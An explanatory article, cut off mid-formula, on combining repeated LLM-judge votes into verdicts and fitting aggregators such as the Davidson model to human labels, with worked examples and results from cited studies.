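# Fitting the aggregator of an LLM judge to human labels: methods, evidence and pitfalls

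## What a judge produces and what calibration adjusts

An LLM judge is a large language model used to rate or compare the outputs of other models. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, filter training data and stand in for human raters, who are slow and expensive. But a judge's answer can change from one run to the next, and its judgments can differ systematically from human ones. Many evaluators therefore ask the judge the same question several times, or ask several judges, and combine the replies. Each reply is a vote, and the aggregator is the rule that turns the votes on one item into a verdict, a score or a probability.

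The simplest aggregator, majority vote, returns the most common reply. Others have a few adjustable numbers, which the evaluator sets by comparing replies with human labels on a small sample. Researchers usually call this step calibration, a word that has two meanings in this literature.

### From prompt to vote

A judge receives an instruction, the user's original question and the text to assess. In the pointwise format, it assesses one answer at a time. The sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) requires some reasoning and then a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In the pairwise format, the judge receives two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The pairwise prompt in *BayesJudge* (2026) allows only a single letter, with C for a tie. The prompt in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) requires an explanation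 first and instructs the judge to disregard the length and order of the answers.

Pointwise scoring often gives two answers the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 67 per cent of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied because the scores took only 20 distinct values. When asked to compare two answers directly, the same judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, nearly always picked one, and this recovered preferences that the coarse scores had hidden. But such picks can be spurious. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two smaller OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of answers of similar quality, and both kept picking winners although their own pointwise scores for the two answers differed on average by less than 0.4 points out of 10.

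A tie vote means that the judge finds neither answer better, and how often a judge votes for a tie depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried three versions of one prompt on 336 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations that human raters had called equal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash voted for a tie 12 per cent of the time under one version and 38 per cent under another. Removing the tie option made the model favour whichever translation came first more strongly, by 385 votes to 287, compared with 220 to 199 when ties were allowed.

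### Why repeated runs differ

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token, so repeated runs should produce the same output, but often they don't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, traces the cause mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that in models that reason before they answer, a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

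Yagubyan ran each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6 per cent of runs disagreed with the judge's majority verdict; at temperature zero, the figure fell to 2.8 per cent for one model and 7.9 per cent for the other. About half the pairs were nearly stable, and the instability was concentrated in the rest. The comparisons were deliberately close. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of the disagreement may come from position rather than chance. A majority of 11 runs matched the majority of all 50 about 95 per cent of the time, but this measures only the judge's consistency, and a human might disagree with both majorities.

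When a judge answers without reasoning first, its uncertainty can be read directly from its token probabilities, without repeated runs. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean of the judge's distribution over possible ratings beat the single most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons. Reasoning narrows that distribution because the model has already settled on one line of argument by the time it writes its verdict. For reasoning judges, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, sample several complete runs and use the share that ends in each verdict as the judge's probability for that verdict.

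### Twelve votes on one pair

Suppose a judge compares two translations of a Chinese sentence. Following the procedure of Dadkhahi and colleagues, the evaluator collects 12 votes, six with the first translation shown as A and six with the order swapped. In the original order, the judge returns A five times and B once. In the swapped order, it returns A three times, "same" once and B twice, but here A counts for the second translation and B for the first. With +1 for "first better", 0 for a tie and −1 for "second better", the tally is seven votes of +1, one of 0 and four of −1. The judge chose A in eight of the 12 runs, which suggests a bias towards the translation shown first. If all 12 runs had used the original order, that bias would have looked like a strong preference for the first translation.

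Majority vote returns +1, "first better". Averaging the votes gives (7 − 4)/12 = 0.25, which rounds to 0, a tie. These two reasonable rules disagree even before any fitting.

Dadkhahi and colleagues instead fit the three parameters of a Davidson model, a probability model for comparisons that allows ties. With their average fitted values for Chinese-to-English translation, the 7–1–4 tally gives probabilities of 0.556 for "first better", 0.075 for a tie and 0.369 for "second better". With their average values for a set of mathematics answers, the same tally gives 0.049, 0.932 and 0.019, which changes the verdict from "first better" to a tie.

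The reversal comes from the reference labels, the human or ground-truth answers to which the evaluator fits the aggregator. Only 18 per cent of the translation pairs are labelled ties, compared with half of the mathematics pairs, where two acceptable or two unacceptable answers count as a tie. The judge mostly picks a winner in the mathematics set, so the fitted rule compensates by treating a weak majority as a tie.

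The votes may also come from a panel of different judges. Repeating one judge cannot remove an error that it makes in every run, but another model may not share that error. Yagubyan's two judges preferred the same answer in only 22 of the 29 pairs. Judges can also differ in strictness, and *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) rescales each panel member's scores to human scores before combining them.

### Two meanings of calibration

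JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement science, defines calibration in two steps. The first establishes how an instrument's readings correspond to known values, and the second uses that relation to turn new readings into results. If a kitchen scale shows 520 grams for a 500-gram weight, its owner can subtract 20 grams from the reading without changing the scale. JCGM has a separate term for changing the scale until it shows 500, *adjustment of a measuring system*.

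Much of the work on judges uses "calibration" in this first sense. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) reports that one judge, Qwen2.5, consistently scored conversations too low. One correction it tests shifts and rescales the judge's scores so that their mean and standard deviation match those of the human scores. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) matches the whole distribution to the human one, so that a score at the judge's 80th percentile becomes the score at the human 80th percentile. Neither correction can reverse the order in which a judge ranks two answers, even when that order is wrong.

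The second meaning comes from forecasting. When a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it should rain on about 70 per cent of those days. Maia Polo and colleagues require that, among the items for which the corrected judge gives a label probability *p*, humans assign that label to a share *p*. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) tests a similar property by sorting predictions into bins and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the observed rate. The average gap was 0.054 when tested against 7,080 human grades.

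A judge can have either property without the other. Three imaginary judges assess the same 100 answers. Human raters accept 70 of these answers and give them an average score of 7 out of 10.

| Judge | Average score | Stated chance that humans accept | Answers that humans accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7, after adding 2 to every score | 90% for all 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Y | 5, uncorrected | 90% for 50 answers, 50% for the other 50 | 45 of 50, and 25 of 50 |
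| Z | 5, uncorrected | 70% for all 100 | 70 of 100 |

Judge X's scores agree with the human average, but its probabilities are far too confident. Judge Y scores everything two points too low, but its probabilities are exactly right. Judge Z's probabilities are also exactly right, even though it cannot distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Some papers use the word even more loosely. *PRECISE* (2026) calls a judge's calibration excellent because relevant documents received high scores and irrelevant ones low scores. Those scores show how well the judge separates the two groups. A judge that gave every relevant document 0.8 and every irrelevant one 0.4 would separate them perfectly, but its probabilities would still be wrong.

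### Scoring a probability and scoring a verdict

Fitting an aggregator requires a measure of how bad a prediction was. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster can get her best expected score by reporting the probabilities she believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. They treat higher scores as better, but most of the more recent literature treats the score as a loss to minimise, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

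Log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true label, is a strictly proper rule of this kind. Judge Z gives every answer 70 per cent and is calibrated, and its average loss is 0.61 per answer. Judge X gives every answer 90 per cent and has an average loss of 0.76, mostly because each of the 30 answers that humans rejected adds a loss of 2.3. Judge Y has the lowest average loss, 0.51, because its probabilities are calibrated and also distinguish between answers.

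Mean absolute error (MAE) measures verdicts instead. On the scale −1, 0, +1, a reversed preference costs 2 and a mistake between a tie and a preference costs 1; MAE is the average cost over all items. The 7–1–4 comparison, with the probabilities from the translation fit, shows how the two measures treat a single item:

| Reference label | Log loss | Absolute error of the verdict "first better" |
|---|---|---|
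| First better | −ln 0.556 = 0.59 | 0 |
| Tie | −ln 0.075 = 2.59 | 1 |
| Second better | −ln 0.369 = 1.00 | 2 |

Weighting the last column by the three probabilities gives "first better" an expected absolute error of 0.81. The same calculation gives 0.93 for a tie and 1.19 for "second better", so "first better" is the best verdict under MAE.

The worst outcome depends on the measure. Log loss is highest for a tie because the model gave that label the lowest probability. It does not account for the order of the labels, in which a tie lies between the other two. Dadkhahi and colleagues fit their model with DRPS, a proper scoring rule that does account for the order. MAE does not depend on the model's confidence, so if the probability of "first better" rose from 0.556 to 0.95, the verdict and its error would stay the same.

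### Calibration set and evaluation set

A sufficiently flexible aggregator could memorise the labels of the 50 items used to fit it and score perfectly on them, yet be useless on new items. Even an aggregator with only three fitted numbers overfits slightly. Evaluators therefore divide the labelled items into a calibration set, used to fit the aggregator, and an evaluation set, used only to measure the result. Dadkhahi and colleagues drew 5 per cent of each dataset for calibration, about 50 items in most cases, and tested on the rest. They repeated the random division 100 times so that their results would not depend on a single split.

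Trying ten aggregators on the evaluation set and keeping the best is a form of fitting, and so is rewriting a prompt until the judge agrees with the labels. After either, the evaluation set is no longer an independent test. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) therefore uses one set of labels to fit an aggregator and separate validation labels to select among the options.

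Researchers with a thousand labelled items can fit on some of them and still have enough left for testing. An evaluator with a hundred who fits on 50 has only 50 left, and an accuracy of 60 per cent measured on 50 items has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

### Where to spend a hundred labels

Human labels can be used to fit the aggregator, as in the 12-vote example, which leaves the votes unchanged but combines them differently. They can also be used to improve the judge's prompt, which changes the votes themselves. *Dr-CiK* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, rewrote each judge's prompt until the judge was at least as strict as the majority of human reviewers. It calls this calibration, though in JCGM's terms it is closer to adjustment. A better prompt can correct a case in which all 12 votes go to the wrong answer, an error that can't be detected from the tally.

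The evaluator could instead leave every verdict alone and correct only the final average, using the labels to estimate how often the judge accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones (its sensitivity and specificity). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares estimators that use labels to correct the average. This may be enough for someone who publishes a single success rate, since individual mistakes don't matter once the average is right, but it doesn't help someone who uses the verdicts to choose between answers.

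Dadkhahi and colleagues regard prompt design and aggregator fitting as separate sources of improvement. In their test, fitting the aggregator lowered MAE by about 0.04 under each of two quite different prompts. But both prompts were fixed in advance, and the calibration labels were not used to improve either one, so the test does not show whether an evaluator with a hundred labels would gain more by using them to improve the prompt or to fit the aggregator.

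## The case against fitting an aggregator

Instead of fitting an aggregator to a hundred human labels, an evaluator can trust the judge's votes and keep every label for testing. Another option is to use the labels to improve the judge, so that its votes need less correction.

### Trusting the votes

Majority vote has no parameters to fit, so it needs no labelled data, can't overfit, and has no settings that new data could make out of date. A theorem Condorcet published in 1785 also supports it. If voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 1.

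The mean of the judge's ratings needs no labels either, and it uses more of the judge's output than the mode, the single most likely rating. Wang and colleagues compared the two using GPT-4o and three small open models, all from 2024, as judges. They tested them on 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench, two collections that mark one answer in each pair as better. A judge earned one point for picking that answer and half a point for a tie. When the judges scored RewardBench answers one at a time on a nine-point scale, without reasoning first, using the mean instead of the mode raised accuracy from 84.0 to 88.0 per cent for GPT-4o and from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

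Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely rating was the same for both answers in 17 per cent of pairs, and the mean was right on 72 per cent of those. A tie scores 0.5, so scoring 0.72 on these pairs instead adds 3.7 percentage points overall, almost the whole difference. For Llama, which tied on 35 per cent of pairs and where the mean was right on 69 per cent of those, the same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points.

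But every pair in this test had a better answer, so predicting a tie could never be correct. About half of the mathematics pairs that Dadkhahi and colleagues used are labelled as ties, and a rule that always picks a winner gets all of those wrong.

Averaging the judge's probabilities across the two presentation orders before choosing a winner also helped. When a judge reverses its preference after the answers swap places, the two verdicts cancel out, but the probabilities still show which preference was stronger. In one set of RewardBench comparisons, this raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7 to 73.1 per cent.

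Wang and colleagues also ran each judge with and without a short written explanation before the verdict. When the judge gave scores and the researchers took the mean, accuracy was higher without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. The explanation narrowed the distribution being averaged. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings of single RewardBench answers was 0.039 with an explanation and 0.103 without. Small models that had to name the better answer outright did need the explanation. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, an open model specialised in evaluation, fell from 75.4 to 33.4 per cent on MT-Bench. The researchers tried only one reasoning prompt per setting and didn't average over many reasoning runs, so their results are weak evidence about judges that always reason at length.

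### Weighting judges without labels

A panel's judges may differ in quality, and equal votes don't account for this. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates each observer's error rates from the votes alone, and evaluators now apply it to language models. The method treats the correct label of each item as unknown and estimates both how common each label is and how often each judge gives each verdict when a given label is correct.

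The calculation usually starts by taking the majority verdicts as provisional labels. It counts each judge's errors against these labels, then recalculates the probability of each label, giving more weight to judges that made fewer errors. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing much. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which uses the method to flag doubtful verdicts, states the method's main assumption, which is that the judges' votes are independent given the correct label.

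Agreement between judges can reveal how accurate they are. Suppose half of all answers are good, and judge A is right 90 per cent of the time and judges B and C 60 per cent of the time, on good and bad answers alike. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58 per cent of cases. A and C also agree in 58 per cent of cases, but B and C agree in only 52 per cent.

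Now define a judge's skill *r* as twice its accuracy minus one, so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. If errors are independent, twice the agreement rate minus one equals the product of the two skills. This gives 0.16 for A with B, 0.16 for A with C and 0.04 for B with C. Therefore

*r*<sub>A</sub>² = (0.16 × 0.16) / 0.04 = 0.64,

so A's skill is 0.8 and its accuracy 90 per cent, recovered without a single label. If A accepts an answer that B and C reject, the probability that the answer is good is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8. A outvotes the other two.

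The equation has a second solution, −0.8, in which all three judges are wrong more often than right. Agreement rates can't rule this out. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority votes.

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, weight judges of pairwise comparisons. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer *i* beats answer *j* depends only on the difference between their qualities, *s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>*. Their extension, BT-σ, divides that difference by a number σ<sub>k</sub> for each judge *k*:

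P<sub>k</sub>(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>*) / σ<sub>k</sub>)).

If two answers differ in quality by 1, a judge with σ = 0.5 should give the better one an 88 per cent probability of winning, and a judge with σ = 2 only 62 per cent. An optimiser finds the qualities and σ values that best match the probabilities from all the judges. Each judge's influence on the ranking is proportional to 1/σ, so the first judge has four times as much influence as the second. BT-σ is therefore also a fitted aggregator, though the fit uses no human labels.

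Contradictory preferences make σ large. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of qualities can reproduce all three preferences, so the model fits best by predicting probabilities close to one half.

Qian and colleagues tested eight open models on SummEval, which has 16 machine-written summaries for each of 100 news articles. They measured the rank correlation with human scores, averaged over four aspects of quality. Averaging the judges' probabilities gave 0.452, Bradley–Terry with equal judges gave 0.494, and BT-σ gave 0.505. A version that used human labels to rescale each judge's probabilities reached only 0.502, even though the researchers fitted it on the same items they used to test it. On a set of dialogue responses, BT-σ scored 0.598 and that version scored 0.584.

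This is good evidence that a panel can work without labels, but two other results weaken it. Gemma-2-9B alone, with ordinary Bradley–Terry, scored 0.504 on SummEval, so the other seven judges added almost nothing to the best one. The learned weights also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across the judges, 1/σ correlated at 0.90 with freedom from circular preferences and at 0.72 with agreement with humans.

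### Errors that all the votes share

A judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent, so BT-σ would give it a large weight. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that such a bias may remain in the final ranking if most of the judges share it. They write that without labels, one cannot tell a consistent biased majority from a correct minority.

Dawid–Skene can fail even more badly. In the three-judge example, suppose C always copies B. The figure for B with C rises from 0.04 to 1, and the same equation now gives A a skill of 0.16, or 58 per cent accuracy, while B and C come out as perfect. The method then gives no weight to A, the only good judge, because B and C make identical mistakes.

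Repeated votes from one judge have the same problem. Suppose an answer cites a court case that doesn't exist, and a judge accepts the answer in 80 per cent of runs because it reads well. A single run catches the error one time in five, but a majority of 11 runs catches it only about one time in a hundred, so the extra votes make the verdict worse. A correct answer that the judge also accepts in 80 per cent of runs would produce the same tallies, so the votes can't distinguish the two. A minority veto, which rejects an answer when even a few votes go against it, would catch more of the false citations but reject these correct answers just as often.

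This happened in Dadkhahi and colleagues' factuality set, where 53 per cent of the pairs are labelled as ties but majority vote returned a tie for only about 6 per cent. Increasing the number of votes from four to 12 raised majority vote's MAE from 0.615 to 0.647, while the error of the rule fitted to labels fell.

Averaging repeated scores doesn't correct a judge's bias either. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) model each score as the answer's true score plus noise that averages to zero, and they give more runs to the answers whose scores vary most. When GPT-4.1 nano rated the helpfulness of 1,000 answers, their method had a worst-case error of 0.265 with 50,000 runs, compared with 0.291 for 100,000 runs spread evenly. But the estimates converge on the judge's own average rating. If the judge overrates an answer by one point in every run, the noise doesn't average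 to zero, and more runs only give a more precise estimate of a score that is one point too high.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that different models often make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority opinion of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine votes equivalent to about 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones. Asking the models to reason first lowered this number to 1.9.

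Kohli then compared ways of combining the nine votes on this task (MNLI), a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI), a choice between two explanations (AlphaNLI) and the answer pairs of RewardBench. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts:

| Rule | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
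| Votes weighted by accuracy on labelled items | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |

These results weaken the case for fitting an aggregator, since labels improved the vote by at most 0.2 points. On SNLI, an evaluator would have done much better by using the labels to pick the best judge and dropping the other eight.

However, weighting judges by accuracy is a weak way to use labels. On MNLI the judges' error rates were all between 28 and 36 per cent, so their weights were nearly equal and could seldom overturn a majority. One weight per judge also can't correct a bias that the whole panel shares. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of the mistakes were items they labelled as contradictions and humans didn't, although only 16.5 per cent of all items were contradictions. An aggregator that learned from labels how often a vote for "contradiction"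 is mistaken could adjust for this bias, but it still couldn't distinguish a mistaken verdict from a correct one when the votes were identical.

### Spending the labels on the judge

Those two items can be separated only if the judge scores them differently. This is the strongest reason to use labels to improve the judge itself, through better criteria, labelled examples or further training.

In *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023), Liu, Yang and colleagues made an early attempt to improve the criteria, using a method called AutoCalibrate. They showed GPT-4 different samples of text with expert scores and asked it to infer the criteria behind the scores, which produced several drafts. They tested each draft against the expert labels, kept the best, and had GPT-4 revise the criteria after seeing the cases where its scores differed most from the experts'. They then chose the criteria that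 produced the scores most correlated with the expert labels.

On NewsRoom, a set of news summaries, the criteria raised the average rank correlation with experts from 0.578 to 0.638, and on SummEval from 0.493 to 0.529. The baseline was GPT-4 with no criteria, so the gain over a carefully written prompt might be smaller. G-Eval, another GPT-4 judge, is a more informative comparison. It averaged 20 runs without the better criteria and reached 0.514 on SummEval, slightly below the 0.529 from a single run with them.

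Labelled examples can go in the judge's prompt. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), this raised average agreement with human scores from 0.80 to 0.86 on validation questions. The judge had been too strict about completeness, and the examples reduced its disagreements with humans about completeness from seven to five.

Training changes the judge most, but it requires access to the model's weights, which companies rarely give for their strongest models. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) uses soft prompt tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged and learns a short series of numbers that the model receives alongside the written prompt. Specialised training doesn't guarantee a better judge. When Wang and colleagues took the mean of pointwise scores without explanations, the specialised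 judge Prometheus-2-7B scored 75.2 per cent on RewardBench, while the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.3 per cent.

The most detailed recent test of prompt improvement comes from Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*. Their judges scored streams of 500 turns from online-shopping conversations on a scale from 1 to 5, and a stronger model, GPT-5.4, helped to revise the prompt as human scores came in. One method rewrote the scoring rubric, another searched for the most useful set of labelled examples, and others evolved the whole prompt or added rules to it. After turn 214 the researchers abruptly changed the distribution of human scores. In one type of stream, the median reduction in MAE compared with the original prompt was:

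| Method and judge | Before the change | Just after | End of stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten rubric, GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | −12% | 25% |
| Evolved prompt plus chosen examples, GPT-5.4-nano | 51% | 21% | 27% |
| Added rules and examples, Gemma 4 | 59% | 31% | 51% |
| Chosen examples only, Gemma 4 | 40% | 40% | 32% |

The last revision before the change came at turn 163, so these prompts had cut the error by 40 to 59 per cent with at most 163 labelled turns. That is close to the number of labels an evaluator considering a fitted aggregator would have, and the improvement is much larger than most aggregators can achieve. Just after the change, however, the rewritten rubric did worse than the unrevised prompt, which shows that a prompt can be tied to its labels as closely as any fitted number.

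Some of the early gain may have come from learning which scores were typical. Shifting and rescaling the judge's scores might have achieved that part with far less compute, but Kleinkop and colleagues compared only changes to the prompt. They also had a human score for every turn immediately and ran only three streams of each type. Revising the prompt could also take a lot of compute. In an earlier comparison without a change in the data, adding rules and examples to Gemma 4's prompt used about 18.7 million tokens per stream.

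### Two prompts and one fitting method

Dadkhahi and colleagues tested whether a different prompt would make fitting unnecessary. They collected 12 votes on each pair of Chinese-to-English translations under two prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced too many ties when told to answer "same" unless one translation was clearly and significantly better, and too few when asked only which translation was better.

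Fitting the aggregator lowered MAE from 0.537 to 0.497 under the first prompt and from 0.542 to 0.503 under the second. It made ties rarer under one prompt and more common under the other.

The exact gain is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. In the text, the fitted aggregator's MAE under the second prompt is 0.507, which would make the gain 0.035. In the main results, majority vote's MAE under the first prompt is 0.527, which would make the gain there 0.030. On any of these figures, fitting lowered MAE by at least 0.030, while switching prompts changed it by at most 0.015.

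This counters the claim that a reasonable prompt makes fitting unnecessary, but not the stronger claim that labels are more useful in the prompt than in fitting an aggregator, because neither prompt used labels. The two prompts also differed mainly in how readily the judge called a tie, and aggregators are best at correcting errors of that kind.

They came closer to a direct comparison on a set of instruction-following tasks, where they put the roughly 50 calibration labels into the judge's prompt as examples. The fitted aggregator had a clearly lower error. But the judge with examples voted only twice on each pair, once in each order, while the aggregator could use up to 20 votes. Unlike Kleinkop and colleagues, they also didn't search for the most useful examples.

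The comparison tested this method on only 10 random splits of the data, because each new set of examples required new votes from the judge. It tested the aggregator on 100, since the aggregator could be refit to existing votes. An evaluator who wants to use both methods should settle the prompt before fitting the aggregator, because changing the prompt alters the votes and makes the fit out of date. The labels for the fit should come from items that weren't used to improve the prompt, as the judge will probably look more accurate than it is on items that were.

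## Fitting a small model to the vote counts

After choosing a prompt, an evaluator still has to decide how to turn the judge's votes into a verdict. Majority vote treats a 5-to-4 split the same as a 9-to-0 split, and it doesn't adjust for how often the judge votes for a tie. Dadkhahi and colleagues replace it with a formula whose three adjustable numbers together determine how large a lead must be to produce a verdict other than a tie.

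### What a tie vote means

The method grew out of the experiment with equally good translations, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash's tie rate ranged from 12.4 to 37.6 per cent depending on the prompt. The rate varied less for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (19.3 to 24.4 per cent) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (28.9 to 32.6 per cent). These differences are hard to predict from the wording of the prompts. Gemini's tie rate was lowest when the prompt reserved ties for translations with "the same accuracy and fluency", and highest when the two had to be "indistinguishable in quality", which sounds like the stricter test. All the rates were much too low, since humans had judged every pair a tie.

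Removing the tie option would avoid the problem, but it also strengthened Gemini's preference for whichever translation came first. Dadkhahi and colleagues put this bias at 14.5 per cent without the option and 3.1 per cent with it. The 3.1 per cent figure includes the 253 tie votes in the total, but their formula excludes ties and gives 5.0 per cent. Over the same number of votes (672), Qwen3-next-80b, an open model from Alibaba, favoured the second translation by 54 votes without the tie option and the first by four votes with it.

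This is fairly weak evidence that ties reduce position bias. The other two models in the test had almost no such bias without ties, and 672 coin flips would typically produce a difference of about 26 between heads and tails by chance alone. Gemini's tie rate in this test was also 37.6 per cent, the same as under the prompt that produced the most ties of the three. A prompt that produced fewer ties might have removed less of the bias.

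Newer judges are no less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. For *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) built 100 pairs of answers. Both answers in each pair reached the right conclusion, but one left out or weakened a necessary step. Two annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. The researchers then told judges, in increasingly strict terms, to ignore citations and other signs of sourcing. GPT-5.5 picked the complete answer every time under the plain prompt, but in only 2 per cent of comparisons under the strictest one, where it called nearly all the others ties. The strictest prompt was meant as a stress test, but even a milder instruction to put correctness first led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to call ties in 28.5 per cent of comparisons.

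No aggregator could fix the strictest case, because equal and unequal pairs of answers get the same tally. Zhao and colleagues recovered the lost preferences by changing what the judge saw. One model call replaced each answer with a record of its reasoning, without the citations, and another compared the two records. The judges then picked the complete answer at least 96.5 per cent of the time. This cost more than five times as much as a single call. Fitting an aggregator is much cheaper, but it works only if the judge's votes differ at least somewhat between equal and unequal pairs.

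### Two features of a tally

The formula begins by reducing the tally to two numbers. Let *c*<sub>+</sub>, *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>−</sub> be the numbers of votes for the first answer, for a tie and for the second answer, and let *n* be their total. The margin *s* measures how far one answer leads the other, leaving ties aside:

*s* = ½ ln[(*c*<sub>+</sub> + 1) / (*c*<sub>−</sub> + 1)].

The value of *s* is zero when the two answers have equal support and negative when the second leads. A 5-to-4 split gives 0.09 and a 9-to-0 split gives 1.15. Adding 1 to each count keeps *s* finite when one answer gets no votes. It also makes a large unanimous vote count for more than a small one, so 12 to 0 gives 1.28 but 2 to 0 gives only 0.55.

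The tie feature *t* measures how often the judge called a tie:

*t* = ln[(*c*<sub>0</sub> + 1) / (*n* + 1)].

With 12 votes, *t* rises from −2.56 when there are no tie votes to 0 when every vote is a tie.

The formula uses nothing else about the votes. Dadkhahi and colleagues considered giving more weight to runs in which the judge assigned its own text a higher probability, but those probabilities varied too little to help. When asked to state its confidence, the judge almost always reported that it was high.

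### The Davidson model

Roger Davidson published the model in 1970 as an extension of Bradley–Terry. As Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, describe it, each contestant has a strength α, and the three possible outcomes have probabilities in these proportions:

| First wins | Tie | Second wins |
|---|---|---|
| α<sub>1</sub> | δ√(α<sub>1</sub>α<sub>2</sub>) | α<sub>2</sub> |

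δ sets how common ties are. Two equally strong contestants tie with probability δ/(2 + δ), which is one half when δ = 2. Ties become rarer as the strengths move apart. If there is no tie, the odds that the first contestant wins are α<sub>1</sub> to α<sub>2</sub>, as in Bradley–Terry.

Researchers normally use the model to estimate strengths. For example, *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) counts language models' wins and ties against each other over many prompts, then ranks them by the strengths that make those counts most likely.

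Dadkhahi and colleagues use it differently. They don't estimate a strength for each answer, which would be impossible for an answer that appears in only one comparison. They calculate the strengths from the votes, by a formula that is the same for every item, and the outcome that the model predicts is the human label. With α<sub>1</sub> = e<sup>*u*</sup> and α<sub>2</sub> = e<sup>−*u*</sup>, the square root equals 1, and the probabilities are

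P(first better) = e<sup>*u*</sup> / *Z*, P(tie) = e<sup>η</sup> / *Z*, P(second better) = e<sup>−*u*</sup> / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of the three numerators. The two features enter through

*u* = β*s* and η = η<sub>0</sub> + γ*t*.

The evaluator fits β, η<sub>0</sub> and γ. Each has a fairly direct meaning:

- **β** controls how much a lead counts. If the label isn't a tie, the odds in favour of the first answer are [(*c*<sub>+</sub> + 1)/(*c*<sub>−</sub> + 1)]<sup>β</sup>. With β = 1 the odds equal the ratio of the votes after adding 1 to each count. A smaller β makes them more cautious and a larger β more extreme.
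- **η<sub>0</sub>** sets how common ties are in general. Its exponential, e<sup>η<sub>0</sub></sup>, is Davidson's δ for an item on which every vote is a tie.
- **γ** controls how much tie votes count. With γ = 0 they have no effect on η. With γ = 1 the weight of a tie is proportional to (*c*<sub>0</sub> + 1)/(*n* + 1), which is roughly the share of tie votes.

In Davidson's original model, δ is the same for every contest, so letting it vary with the tie votes is an addition. Exchanging the two answers' votes exchanges their probabilities, so the formula can't correct a judge's preference for whichever answer comes first. The evaluator has to deal with that preference before fitting, by collecting half the votes in each order.

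### When to name a winner

The model produces three probabilities, but the evaluator needs a verdict. Dadkhahi and colleagues choose the verdict with the lowest expected absolute error. Write *p*<sub>+</sub>, *p*<sub>0</sub> and *p*<sub>−</sub> for the probabilities of "first better", a tie and "second better". "First better" costs 1 if the label is a tie and 2 if the second answer is better, so its expected cost is *p*<sub>0</sub> + 2*p*<sub>−</sub>. A tie costs 1 whenever there is a winner, so its expected cost is *p*<sub>+</sub> + *p*<sub>−</sub>. "First better" is therefore preferable to a tie when

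*p*<sub>0</sub> + 2*p*<sub>−</sub> < *p*<sub>+</sub> + *p*<sub>−</sub>.

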